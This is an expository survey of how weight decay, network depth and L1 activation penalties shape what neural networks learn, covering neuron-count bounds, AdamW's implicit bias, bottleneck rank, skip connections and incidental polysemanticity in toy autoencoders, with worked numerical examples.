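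Jacot, Hongler and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in L₂-regularized DNNs*, studied deeper networks with several outputs. Widening such a network never raises its lowest attainable cost, meaning training loss plus weight decay, because the added neurons can have zero weights. The paper proves that this minimum stops falling by the time every hidden layer has N(N + 1) neurons, where N is the number of training examples.

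The proof relies on the fact that a layer affects the cost only through two N × N tables. One lists how similar each pair of training examples is before the ReLU, and the other lists the same after it. Both tables are symmetric, so together they contain N(N + 1) independent numbers. Each neuron adds a contribution to both tables. By Carathéodory's theorem, any sum of these contributions equals a weighted sum of at most N(N + 1) of them. Because the ReLU is homogeneous, the network can absorb the weights in this sum by rescaling its neurons.

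Jacot and colleagues also constructed a dataset for which the optimum needs N²/4 neurons, so no general bound can be much lower. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* later reduced the bound to N².

Typical data seem to need far fewer neurons than the bound allows. Jacot and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 1,000 MNIST digits, and on 1,000 examples labelled by a random network whose hidden layers had 10 neurons each. In both cases the cost levelled off at a width of about 10 neurons, while the bound is about a million. They could not guarantee that training had come close to a global minimum. On the second dataset, they kept the best of three runs at each width, because some runs stayed above the plateau even in wide networks.

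The cost can also plateau when a wide network hasn't switched off its spare neurons. When Jacot and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons in each hidden layer on images of three digits, the neurons instead lined up along three rays. Neurons on the same ray have proportional activations, so one neuron could replace each group.

### Whether training finds the sparse optimum

Under gradient descent, weight decay shrinks weights towards zero slowly. Take a neuron with one input weight and one output weight, both positive and equal to w, and let g be the rate at which the training loss falls as their product increases. The loss gradient increases each weight at a rate of gw, and weight decay reduces it at a rate of λw. The weights grow if g is greater than λ and shrink if it is smaller, the same threshold as for an L1 penalty. But they shrink by a constant proportion at each step, so they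 never reach zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and g = 0, they take about 690,000 steps to shrink by a factor of 1,000.

Yang and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent with weight decay left every unit active on four image-recognition tasks. Their method resets each neuron's input weights to norm 1 after every step and applies the group threshold to its output weights, which can set them exactly to zero. It left about 48% of units active on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and 44% on photographs of house numbers, with slightly higher accuracy on both. On two tasks using MNIST, it left at least 98% active. Yang and colleagues chose the penalty strength for accuracy, so the method can produce sparser networks than these.

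A much sparser solution can exist close to the one that training found. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* examined an image classifier, VGG-19, after training with weight decay on CIFAR-10. Its last hidden layer had 512 neurons, but their activations spanned only about 10 dimensions and the network had 10 outputs, so the theory predicts that 10 × 10 = 100 neurons are enough. Solving a group lasso problem for that layer's output weights left 99 neurons, while accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90% and the sum of squared weights barely changed. In another classifier, AlexNet, the same procedure cut a layer from 4,096 neurons to 555. The sum of squared weights fell by 16% with almost no change in the training loss, so the original training had not reached the minimum.

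Training can also get stuck at zero when zero is not the best value. The gradient for a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weights and vice versa, so a neuron whose input and output weights are all zero stays that way. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization*, give an example with more factors, where a parameter x is written as yᴷ for an odd K of at least 3. If the best value is x = 1 and training starts at y = −1, gradient descent with a small learning rate never gets past zero, because the gradient contains the factor yᴷ⁻¹. Dividing the step by that factor allows y to reach 1.

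Weight decay shrinks the values it keeps, as L1 does, but because weights near zero change slowly, switching it off late in training can undo this shrinkage without losing the sparsity. *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow* (2025) tested this by recovering a hidden matrix, written as a product of factors, from a limited number of measurements. Using weight decay for 2,500 steps and then none gave a smaller error than using it throughout or not at all. When the matrix was instead a single table of weights under an L1-type penalty, the penalty's effect disappeared once it was switched off. This difference fits the calculation above, in which a product's weights grow in proportion to their size, so the large ones recover while those near zero barely move.

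### AdamW and decoupled decay

Large language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's recent average gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size, so its steps are about the same size whether the gradient is large or small. It applies the same division to the gradient of an L2 penalty added to the loss. AdamW instead uses decoupled weight decay, which leaves the penalty out of the loss and shrinks every weight by a fixed proportion at each step. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) shows that the two approaches are identical for plain stochastic gradient descent. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) points out that they differ for Adam and even for gradient descent with momentum.

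This difference undermines the derivation of the group lasso. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, studied AdamW when it uses all the data at every step, under standard conditions on its settings. They proved that if it converges, it converges to a solution of a different problem. That problem is to minimise the original loss, without any penalty, while keeping every weight between −1/λ and 1/λ. If the loss is not convex, the solution may be only locally optimal. With λ = 0.1, weights can range from −10 to 10. The neuron with norms 4 and 1 and its balanced version with norms 2 and 2 both satisfy this limit, so AdamW's objective does not favour the balanced version. It also does not favour merging neurons or setting them to zero.

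In the one-weight calculation, the push from the loss under gradient descent shrinks along with the neuron, so weight decay can keep shrinking the neuron towards zero. Under Adam, the push stays about the same size as long as the gradient keeps its sign, while the decay term λw shrinks with the weight. A small but slightly useful neuron therefore grows. AdamW can still shrink a neuron that is inactive for every training example, because the loss gradient for that neuron is exactly zero.

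Unlike an L2 penalty, AdamW is also sensitive to how a signal is spread across the inputs. *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2* (2026) added a misleading cue to digit images, either as a patch in one corner or as a tint of equal total strength. The two versions were equivalent for gradient descent with L2 but not for AdamW. The experiment used a single task and a network with 64 hidden units.

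Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, calculated which penalty decoupled weight decay amounts to when each weight x is a product of L factors. They replaced Adam with a simpler method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Under this method, decoupled decay acts like a penalty on |x| raised to the power 1 + 1/L, whereas weight decay under gradient descent with two factors acts like an L1 penalty, as derived above. For two factors the power is 1.5, and the penalty's pull fades near zero, so it produces no exact zeros. The penalty approaches L1 only as the number of factors grows. When they rewrote the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, as products, AdamW made the weights sparser only when the products had many factors, such as 10, and the decay was strong.

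## How depth turns weight decay into a low-dimensional middle

In a network with several hidden layers, weight decay favours functions that pass through only a few dimensions in the middle, and this effect strengthens with depth.

### The cost of a deep linear network

The effect is easiest to calculate for a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by L weight matrices in turn, with no non-linear functions between them. This is the same as multiplying by a single matrix A, the product of all L, so extra layers don't let the network compute anything new. But they change the representation cost of A, which is the smallest sum of squared weights that produces it.

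If every layer is a single positive number and the product must be s, the sum of squares is smallest when all L numbers are equal. Each is then s^(1/L), and the cost is L × s^(2/L). A larger matrix stretches its input by different amounts along perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, and the number of non-zero ones is its rank. The costs of the directions add up:

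R(A; L) = L × (s₁^(2/L) + s₂^(2/L) + …).

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) states this result for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is smaller.

Given a pair of numbers, the matrix diag(1, 0) keeps the first and replaces the second with zero, while diag(0.5, 0.5) halves both.

| Depth L | Cost of diag(1, 0) | Cost of diag(0.5, 0.5) | Ratio |
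|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 10 | 17.4 | 1.74 |
| 50 | 50 | 97.3 | 1.95 |

At depth 2, the weight decay penalty is twice the sum of the singular values, so it acts as an L1 penalty on them and is the same for the two matrices. As the depth L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every non-zero singular value s. Each direction then adds about L to the penalty, however weakly the matrix transmits it, and the total approaches L times the rank.

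The table also shows that the penalty is not convex in deeper networks. At depth 10, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) each have a penalty of 10, but their average, diag(0.5, 0.5), has a penalty of 17.4. If the penalty were convex, the average's penalty would be at most 10. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) proves that the penalty is also not convex for ReLU networks with more than two layers of weights, if they have at least two inputs and two outputs.

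### Bottleneck rank

A ReLU network computes a non-linear function, so it needs a different definition of rank. The bottleneck rank of a function f is the smallest k for which

f(x) = h(g(x)),

where g turns the input into k numbers and h turns those k numbers into the output. Both have to be piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, like the functions that ReLU networks compute. Suppose f takes three numbers with sum t and returns the pair (t, |t|). Its bottleneck rank is 1, because g can compute t and h can compute both outputs from it. The outputs themselves do not lie on a straight line, so linear methods such as principal component analysis would count two dimensions.

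There is no explicit formula for the representation cost of a deep ReLU network. Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, approximates it for large depths with the expansion

R(f; L) = L × R₀(f) + R₁(f) + R₂(f)/L + …

For a linear network, R₀ is the rank and R₁ is twice the logarithm of the product of the non-zero singular values. For diag(0.5, 0.5) at depth 10, the approximation is 10R₀ + R₁ = 20 − 2.8 = 17.2, close to the exact cost of 17.4.

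In the non-linear case, R₀ still behaves like a number of dimensions, while R₁ measures how irregular the function is. Near almost any input x, a matrix called the Jacobian gives the change in a piecewise linear function's outputs for a small change in its inputs. Jacot proved that R₁ is at least twice the logarithm of the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values, at any x where the Jacobian has rank R₀. A function that is steep in every direction along which it varies therefore has a large R₁. Since R₀ is multiplied by L and R₁ is not, greater depth gives more weight to using few dimensions relative to keeping the function smooth.

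Jacot conjectures that R₀ always equals the bottleneck rank. In an earlier paper, Jacot proved that R₀ lies between the largest rank of the Jacobian and the bottleneck rank. These bounds are equal for any function that is linear apart from an invertible transformation of the input and another of the output, but they can differ for other functions. For example, if a network has to return points on a circle unchanged, the Jacobian along the circle has rank 1, but a continuous code needs two numbers to tell all the points apart. The bounds then show only that R₀ is between 1 and 2.

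The conjecture still appears to be open. Ongie and Parhi extended the representation cost to functions that ReLU networks can approximate but not compute exactly. The lower bound from the Jacobian also holds for this extended cost, but they leave open whether the bottleneck rank is still an upper bound.

### Compressing, carrying and expanding

The upper bound comes from constructing a network in three parts. The first few layers compute g, the last few compute h, and the layers between them pass on the k numbers unchanged. ReLU does not change these numbers if they are never negative. Each middle layer needs k singular values equal to 1, so it adds k to the sum of squared weights, and a deep network consists mostly of such layers.

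Suppose a network can compute the same function in two ways. The first has two dimensions in the middle, and the six outer layers that compute g and h add 30 to the weight-decay penalty. The second has three dimensions in the middle and simpler outer layers, which add 20. Each middle layer adds 1 per dimension. In a 10-layer network, the penalties are 30 + 4 × 2 = 38 and 20 + 4 × 3 = 32, so three dimensions give the lower penalty. In a 30-layer network, they are 30 + 24 × 2 = 78 and 20 + 24 × 3 = 92, so two dimensions give the lower one.

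Jacot proved that networks close to the lowest possible cost must have this structure in most of their weight matrices. Suppose the squared weights add up to at most kL + c, and the Jacobian has rank k at some input. Then each weight matrix is close to a matrix with k singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The squared differences, added up over all layers, are at most

D = c − 2 log |J|,

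where |J| is the product of the Jacobian's non-zero singular values. The proof uses the fact that |J| cannot exceed the product of the k largest singular values of every layer. If some layers shrink the signal, others have to amplify it, and this costs more than leaving it unchanged throughout.

Because D limits the sum over all layers, most layers in a very deep network must have a small difference. If D is 10 and there are 1,000 layers, at least 90% of them have a squared difference of at most 0.1. With 25 layers, the same calculation gives a limit of 4, which is uninformative when k is 2 because even a matrix of zeros would have a squared difference of only 2. The theorem also doesn't identify which layers have the low rank.

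Low-rank weights do not guarantee low-dimensional activations, because a very large activation can still get through a small singular value. Jacot gives an example where this is a real possibility, a function that takes three numbers between 0 and 1 and returns

(x, y, z + a × ReLU(x − y)).

A network can compute this function with close to the minimum weight-decay penalty by enlarging x and y a little in each layer of its first half while shrinking z. Halfway through, the correction to z is tiny, so adding it barely increases the penalty. The remaining layers undo the scaling. As the depth increases, the activations in the middle grow without limit.

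A large learning rate can rule out such solutions, because gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only at a minimum where the curvature of the loss is at most 2/η. Jacot considers learning rates proportional to 1/L, for which the curvature can grow no faster than the depth L. If the weights are also balanced, as in the neural balance theorem, and their squared norm is close to the minimum, the activations stay bounded in almost every layer. The inputs to the ReLUs in those layers are then approximately k-dimensional, with the next singular value shrinking as 1/√L. A much smaller learning rate would not give this guarantee.

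### An experiment with a true rank of 2

Jacot tested the theory on artificial data with a known bottleneck rank. Each example started as eight random numbers. One random network turned all eight into an input of 20 numbers, and another turned the first two into an output of 20 numbers. The correct function has bottleneck rank 2, because it can recover the first two numbers from the input and compute the output from them.

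Jacot trained networks of many depths with a weight decay strength of 0.001 and counted the singular values above 0.1 in the middle weight matrix. The rank decreased in steps as the depth increased. While the rank stayed at k, each added layer increased the sum of squared weights by about k, as the term L × R₀ predicts. The layers near the input and output barely changed, and only the low-rank middle became longer. Shallower networks often used more than two dimensions. Beyond 25 layers, training failed and all the weights went to zero.

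Setting every weight to zero is a local minimum for any network with weight decay, no biases and L > 2 layers of weights. If all the weights are of small size ε, the output is proportional to ε^L, so they can reduce the loss only by about that much. The penalty is proportional to ε², which is much larger. Jacot notes that a small enough weight decay should in theory avoid solutions that fail to fit the data, so the limit of 25 layers comes from this experiment's settings.

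A network can also use too few dimensions and still fit the training data. A function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set with distinct inputs, because g can place the examples at different points on a line and h can map each point to the right output. But the output of h then has to change a lot over very short distances, which makes R₁ large. For N examples and a true rank of 2, the lower bound on R₁ grows like log N, which is about 7 for 1,000 examples and 14 for a million. Using one dimension fewer reduces the penalty by about L, so in a deep enough network the rank-1 fit has the lower total penalty.

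Jacot never saw training find such a fit. One possible reason is that rank-1 fits tend to lie in very narrow minima, where gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle. Jacot proved this for rank-1 fits whose cost is not too far above the minimum, but has no proof for higher ranks that are still too low. The theory therefore does not fully explain why the networks stopped at the correct rank.

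### Keeping what the output needs

Such a network resembles an autoencoder in having wide ends and a low-dimensional middle, but the middle keeps only the information needed to compute the output. In Jacot's experiment, two dimensions were enough to predict the output but not to reconstruct the input, which depends on eight numbers. If the network had been trained to return the input, the bottleneck rank would have been 8.

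Another of Jacot's experiments trained a network with 25 layers of 200 neurons to predict the loss at each step of a small optimisation run from its starting point, a high-dimensional vector. These losses depend almost entirely on two numbers, the vector's position along a fixed axis and its distance from that axis. The trained network had two large singular values in its middle layers. By the second hidden layer, starting points that differed only by a rotation around the axis had nearly the same activations, so the network had learned this symmetry of the task by discarding the angle.

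The implicit rank-minimising autoencoder of 2020 uses depth to obtain a low-dimensional code in a reconstruction task. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) describes the method as inserting several linear layers between the encoder and the decoder, without a narrow layer, a rank penalty or any change to the reconstruction loss. These layers multiply out to a single matrix, so they don't restrict what the autoencoder can compute. The tendency towards a low-dimensional code must therefore come from training that matrix as a product.

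*Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* points out that a product of matrices can never have a higher rank than any of its factors. This alone does not explain the low-dimensional middle, since a product of invertible matrices is also invertible. Weight decay would give a reason through the cost formula for linear networks. Even without weight decay, gradient descent from small initial weights tends to learn the directions of a deep linear network one after another.

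### Frequencies in convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same filter at every position of an image. Each filter produces a channel, a map with one value for each position, and any such map is a sum of waves with different frequencies. *Which Frequencies do CNNs Need?* (Wen and Jacot, 2024) extends the theory to these networks. The middle layers keep a few frequencies in a few channels, instead of a few arbitrary directions.

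In the version of the bottleneck rank for convolutional networks, the penalty on a frequency depends on pooling, which combines neighbouring positions and often weakens high frequencies. If pooling leaves a frequency at full strength, each middle layer can transmit it with a singular value of 1, for a penalty of 1. If pooling halves the frequency's strength, the weights in every layer must double it to compensate, which takes a singular value of 2 and raises the penalty to 4. Networks whose pooling weakens high frequencies therefore favour low ones.

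Wen and Jacot proved that R₀ is at most this convolutional rank and derived lower bounds from the Jacobian, but that the two are always equal is again a conjecture. They also proved that reducing the resolution in the middle of the network leaves R₀ unchanged for functions that need only low frequencies there. This offers a reason for the common practice of downsampling.

They call the resulting representations "highly interpretable" because they contain few dimensions and low frequencies, but the individual neurons may still be uninformative. If only the lowest frequency remains, every position in a channel has the same value, so a channel with 1,000 positions has 1,000 active neurons but transmits only one number.

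### Networks with skip connections

Many modern networks, including transformers, have skip connections, which add the input of each block of layers to its output. A block whose weights are all zero therefore passes its input on unchanged. The middle of the network can then carry any number of dimensions without increasing the weight decay penalty, which seems to remove the reason for a low rank.

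Boix-Adsera (2025), in *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank*, shows that the preference can survive because these networks also have weight matrices before the first block and after the last one. To transmit a direction strongly, the network can use large weights in those two matrices or amplify the signal gradually in the blocks. For an infinitely deep linear network with two weight matrices in each block, a singular value s costs

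s if s ≤ μ, and μ × (1 + log(s/μ)) if s > μ,

where μ is the strength of weight decay in the blocks relative to the two outer matrices. With μ = 0.01, diag(1, 0) costs 0.056 and diag(0.5, 0.5) costs 0.098, so the network prefers a single direction. With μ = 1, both cost 1.

Ordinary weight decay treats all weights alike, which corresponds to μ = 1. The preference for low rank then depends on the size of the matrix's entries. For example, diag(100, 0) has a penalty of 5.6 and diag(50, 50) has a penalty of 9.8, although the smaller versions were tied. Boix-Adsera also shows that ReLU networks with skip connections tend towards a low bottleneck rank when μ is small, so depth alone is not enough to produce a low-dimensional middle in these networks.

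### When training reaches low rank

Training can produce low rank without any weight decay if the weights start close to zero. The point where all weights are zero is a saddle, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions further out. Gradient descent stays near it for a while and then escapes, and the loss drops suddenly. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that the deeper layers are close to rank 1 in the direction of fastest escape, with the ratio of the first singular value to the second in layer ℓ growing at least like ℓ^(1/4). The guaranteed ratio only doubles from layer 16 to layer 256.

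Bantzis and colleagues saw the effect more clearly in a six-layer network trained on MNIST digits. After the network escaped the first saddle, every layer had one dominant singular value, most visibly in layers 4 to 6, and a second one appeared towards the end of training. They conjecture that gradient descent moves from saddle to saddle, raising the bottleneck rank at each step, and stops at the lowest rank that fits the data. They have proved results only about the first escape.

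The first layers can have a higher rank even then. Bantzis and colleagues give the example of eight points evenly spaced around a circle, with the loss pushing the outputs of neighbouring points in opposite directions. In a network with three layers of weights, the fastest escape with rank 1 in every layer has a speed of 0.41. If the first layer instead has four neurons, pointing right, up, left and down, its weight matrix has rank 2 and the speed is 0.5. In their experiments, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction. They call this a "half-bottleneck" because the network has high-dimensional layers near the input but none near the output.

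Weight decay can also lower the rank long after the network has fitted its training data, so a low training loss does not show that the rank has settled. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, use this to explain grokking, in which a network performs well on new data only long after it has learned the training examples. Under certain assumptions about late training, they proved that the time a deep linear network needs to reach a small loss grows logarithmically as the target gets smaller. Their bound on the time needed to simplify the singular values grows as a power of the target precision. Each tenfold improvement in the loss therefore takes about the same extra time, while each tenfold improvement in the structure can multiply the total time by a constant factor. The analysis applies to ReLU networks only while the set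 of active neurons for each training example stays fixed.

### Low rank that does not come from the task

Weight decay can also lower the rank of a network that has failed to learn its task. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, studied points where the weights stop changing because weight decay exactly cancels the gradient of the loss. At these points, each weight matrix is proportional to its own gradient. They proved that stronger weight decay forces the matrices closer to rank 1 on average, even in networks with few layers.

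One experiment used 1,000 random inputs and a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons. The weight matrices moved closer to rank 1 as weight decay increased, even when the network misclassified many examples. Low rank in a trained network is therefore not enough to show that the task has few dimensions.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori measured stable rank, which compares the overall size of a matrix with its largest singular value. In the more common squared form, it is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a rank of 5 but a stable rank of 1.04. They found stable ranks far below the matrix dimensions in pretrained language models, including Phi-2 and GPT-J, which have about 3 and 6 billion parameters. The weaker directions may still carry information, so a low stable rank does not establish a bottleneck.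 The study also had no versions of these models trained without weight decay, so we cannot tell from its measurements what caused the low stable ranks.

*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) does include such a comparison, for ordinary networks trained on a regression dataset called SGEMM. Activation noise shrank towards zero even without weight decay, but with a weight decay strength of 0.001 it shrank in earlier layers. Only this strength, the largest of the four tested, also aligned the weights with the activations and gave the weights a low-rank bias. Too much weight decay is harmful, as in Jacot's deepest networks. Yunis (2026) found in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that increasing weight decay lowers the rank further until the weights collapse.

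If the weights have low rank, a network may need fewer training examples to perform well on new data. Ledent and colleagues derived a bound in which the number of examples grows roughly as width × rank × depth², ignoring logarithms and some other factors. A bound based on counting parameters grows as width² × depth². With a width of 1,000 and a rank of 10, the low-rank bound is 100 times smaller. Both are upper bounds, so the ratio does not measure how much less data a low-rank network needs.

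### Few directions and many neurons

A low-dimensional layer can still use all its neurons. Suppose a middle layer of four neurons carries one non-negative number t. Its activations could be (t, 0, 0, 0) or (t/2, t/2, t/2, t/2). To pass t on in the same form, the first version needs a weight matrix with a single 1, and the second needs one with all 16 entries equal to 1/4. The squared weights add up to 1 in both cases, so weight decay penalises the two versions equally, just as it penalised one neuron and several copies of it equally.

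The few directions also need not correspond to interpretable features. Suppose two neurons carry non-negative quantities a and b, where b is never smaller than a. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2, so each neuron now responds to both quantities. Neither new value is negative, so both pass through ReLU unchanged, and the weight decay penalty on the middle layers stays the same.

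ReLU rules out some rotations. If a could exceed b, the second value would sometimes be negative and the network would lose information. But the first few layers can also replace a and b with other pairs of numbers that contain the same information. In Jacot's optimisation task, the network's two dimensions matched position and distance only up to such a change of coordinates. The bottleneck rank specifies how many numbers the middle layers have to carry, but not which ones. Unlike an L1 penalty on the activations, it also does little to encourage assigning each number to its own neuron.

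## How an activity penalty assigns features to neurons

Unlike weight decay or depth, an L1 penalty on the activations favours placing each feature on a single neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) found that some neurons still end up with two unrelated features, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random initial weights and the course of training.

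### An autoencoder with one feature per input

The group's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, studies an autoencoder with n inputs and m hidden neurons, where m is at least n. Each input number is one feature. The encoder and decoder share a table of weights W, which has a row for each feature and a column for each neuron, so the output for an input x is

ReLU(WWᵀx).

There are no biases. The hidden layer has no ReLU, so its activations Wᵀx can be negative. Each training example contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. When that is feature i, the hidden activations are row i of W, written Wᵢ, so an L1 penalty on the activations is also a penalty on that row. Output j is then ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ), which should be 1 for feature i and 0 for every other feature. The total loss is

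Σᵢ [(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁].

Without the last term, rotating the hidden layer would leave the loss unchanged, so its individual neurons would have no special meaning.

### Three forces and a threshold

Gradient descent changes each row at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)Wⱼ − λ sign(Wᵢ),

with constant factors absorbed into λ and the unit of time. The first term is the benefit of representing the feature, and it lengthens the row until its norm is 1. The second is interference, which pushes two rows apart when they overlap positively. The third is regularisation, which pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same strength.

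Interference between features matters little at first. The initial weights are random with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, so each feature's row of weights has a norm of about 1 and two rows typically overlap by only about 1/√m. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, one feature's squared positive overlaps with all the others add up to about 0.03.

If interference is ignored, a weight of size a in row i changes at the rate

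(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)a − λ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)(a − θ), where θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²).

Weights larger than the threshold θ grow and smaller ones shrink. For example, if λ = 0.01 and ‖Wᵢ‖² = 0.9, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. The benefit is proportional to the weight, but the L1 pull is the same for weights of every size. An L2 penalty would also pull in proportion to the weight, so all the weights in a row would grow or shrink by the same factor and keep their relative sizes.

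### Why one neuron wins

The threshold moves during training. The norm of a row soon settles to a value at which benefit and regularisation nearly balance, where

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖Wᵢ‖₁.

Substituting this into the formula for θ gives θ ≈ ‖Wᵢ‖²/‖Wᵢ‖₁. This is an average of the sizes of the row's weights, with larger weights counting for more, so it lies between the smallest non-zero size and the largest. The smallest weight is therefore below θ and shrinks to zero, which raises the average, and then the next smallest falls below it.

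In a row with the three weights 0.7, 0.6 and 0.37, the threshold is about 0.59, so only the third weight shrinks. By the time it reaches zero, the other two are about 0.82 and 0.57 and the threshold has risen to about 0.7, so the second weight shrinks too. The first weight is the only one left, and it settles at about 1 − λ/2.

The penalty strength λ no longer affects the threshold, but it still determines how quickly weights are eliminated. The gap between two weights grows in proportion to its size, at a rate of 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖², or about λ‖Wᵢ‖₁. If k weights of similar size remain and the norm is near 1, each weight is about 1/√k and the rate is about λ√k, so eliminating the next large share of them takes about 1/(λ√k). The early rounds are fast because k is large. The last few take about 1/λ and account for most of the total time.

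Under assumptions about the initial weights, *Incidental polysemanticity* proves that ‖Wᵢ‖₁ falls like 1/(λt) with training time t, which corresponds to about 1/(λt)² non-zero weights. Its simulation without interference uses 100,000 neurons and λ = 0.00001, so about 10,000 weights should remain at t = 1,000, 100 at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000.

### When two features share a neuron

A feature usually ends up on the neuron where its initial weight was largest. With m neurons, this is the same neuron for any two given features with probability 1/m. When two features share a neuron in this way, the outcome depends on the signs of their weights.

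If two features have weights of the same sign on a neuron, they interfere. With weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the interference shrinks the larger at a rate of 0.6 × 0.3² = 0.054 and the smaller at a rate of 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.108. The smaller weight usually shrinks to zero, and its feature has to be represented by another neuron. If the weights have opposite signs, the overlap is negative and the output ReLU sets it to zero. Both features then stay on the neuron, one as a positive activation and the other as a negative activation. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a benign collision because it causes no errors.

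There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, each with a probability of 1/m of sharing a preferred neuron and of 1/2 of having opposite signs there. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about

n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/(4m).

For n features and m neurons, the predicted number of polysemantic neurons is n²/(4m). With 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. In models trained with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, the number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to n²/m, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate too.

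It's a little surprising that the estimate works when m = n, because it leaves out what happens to features that lose a neuron. A second way of counting may explain this. Each neuron has two places, one positive and one negative. If the n features end up in random places, with at most one feature in each, a given place is occupied with probability n/(2m). Both places of a neuron are then occupied with probability about n²/(4m²), so across m neurons there are again about n²/(4m) shared neurons.

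Adding neurons is thus an inefficient remedy, since reducing the expected number of shared neurons to one takes n²/4 neurons, or 16,384 for 256 features. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests instead duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further. In this model, the noise would determine which copy each feature settled on, so the two features would separate about half the time.

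The loss doesn't favour giving each feature its own neuron. Whether two features share a neuron or have one each, they are reconstructed equally well and the L1 penalty is about 1 per feature. L1 does make individual neurons meaningful units, because spreading a feature over several neurons raises the penalty.

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also found polysemantic neurons in trained networks that had fewer features than neurons. Its explanation is that features can be encoded in many more ways with overlapping groups of neurons than with separate ones, so training probably has many more overlapping solutions to get stuck in. Likewise, in the autoencoder with 10 features and 10 neurons, fewer than 1% of the ways to fill the 20 places give every feature its own neuron.

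### Sharing in a layer that is too narrow

In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features share directions because there are too few dimensions for all of them. Their network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W now has a column for each feature. It has no L1 penalty, and its hidden layer is narrower than its input. Each feature is absent with probability S and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Errors on some features count more than errors on others.

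One experiment passed 20 features through five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. As the features became rarer, the network first stored the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually put all the features into superposition.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop one feature or store both with opposite signs, as a shared neuron does in the autoencoder above. Suppose both features are equally important and each is present with probability p. Dropping one and always guessing its average strength gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Storing both gives p²/3, because errors occur only when both are present. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many settings and found similarly abrupt switches between ignoring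 a feature, having it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension.

When more than two directions are packed together, some overlaps are positive, and the network needs a negative bias to remove them. In a regular pentagon, the overlap between neighbouring directions is 0.31 times their squared length. If the squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, a single feature of strength 1 comes back as 1 and all the others as 0. But a single feature of strength 0.5 comes back as only 0.28, so the bias removes interference but also makes weak features come back too small.

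Shi and colleagues point out that a ReLU decoder can recover two features that share one dimension almost perfectly if the features are rare enough, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. In these toy models, features no longer need to share dimensions once the hidden layer has one dimension per feature, but incidental polysemanticity can persist in far wider layers.

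### Features that occur together

The autoencoder with the L1 penalty never receives two features at once. A reader of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends heavily on this, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough. When two features that share a neuron are both present at strength 1, their activations of 1 and −1 cancel, and both outputs are zero. Two separate neurons would reproduce both features, so sharing a neuron would no longer give the same loss as using separate ones.

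The group replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. They expected the winner-take-all process to usually dominate, but agreed that this needed testing. No published experiment appears to have varied how often features occur together in this model.

Co-occurrence would probably have to separate the features early in training. Once a feature's other weights have reached zero, giving it a small weight ε on a free neuron improves the reconstruction only in proportion to ε², because the encoder and decoder share the weight. The L1 penalty rises in proportion to ε, so it outweighs the improvement when ε is small. Gradient descent therefore can't move the feature gradually to the free neuron, even if the move would eventually lower the loss, so training for longer, as the objection proposed, may not help.

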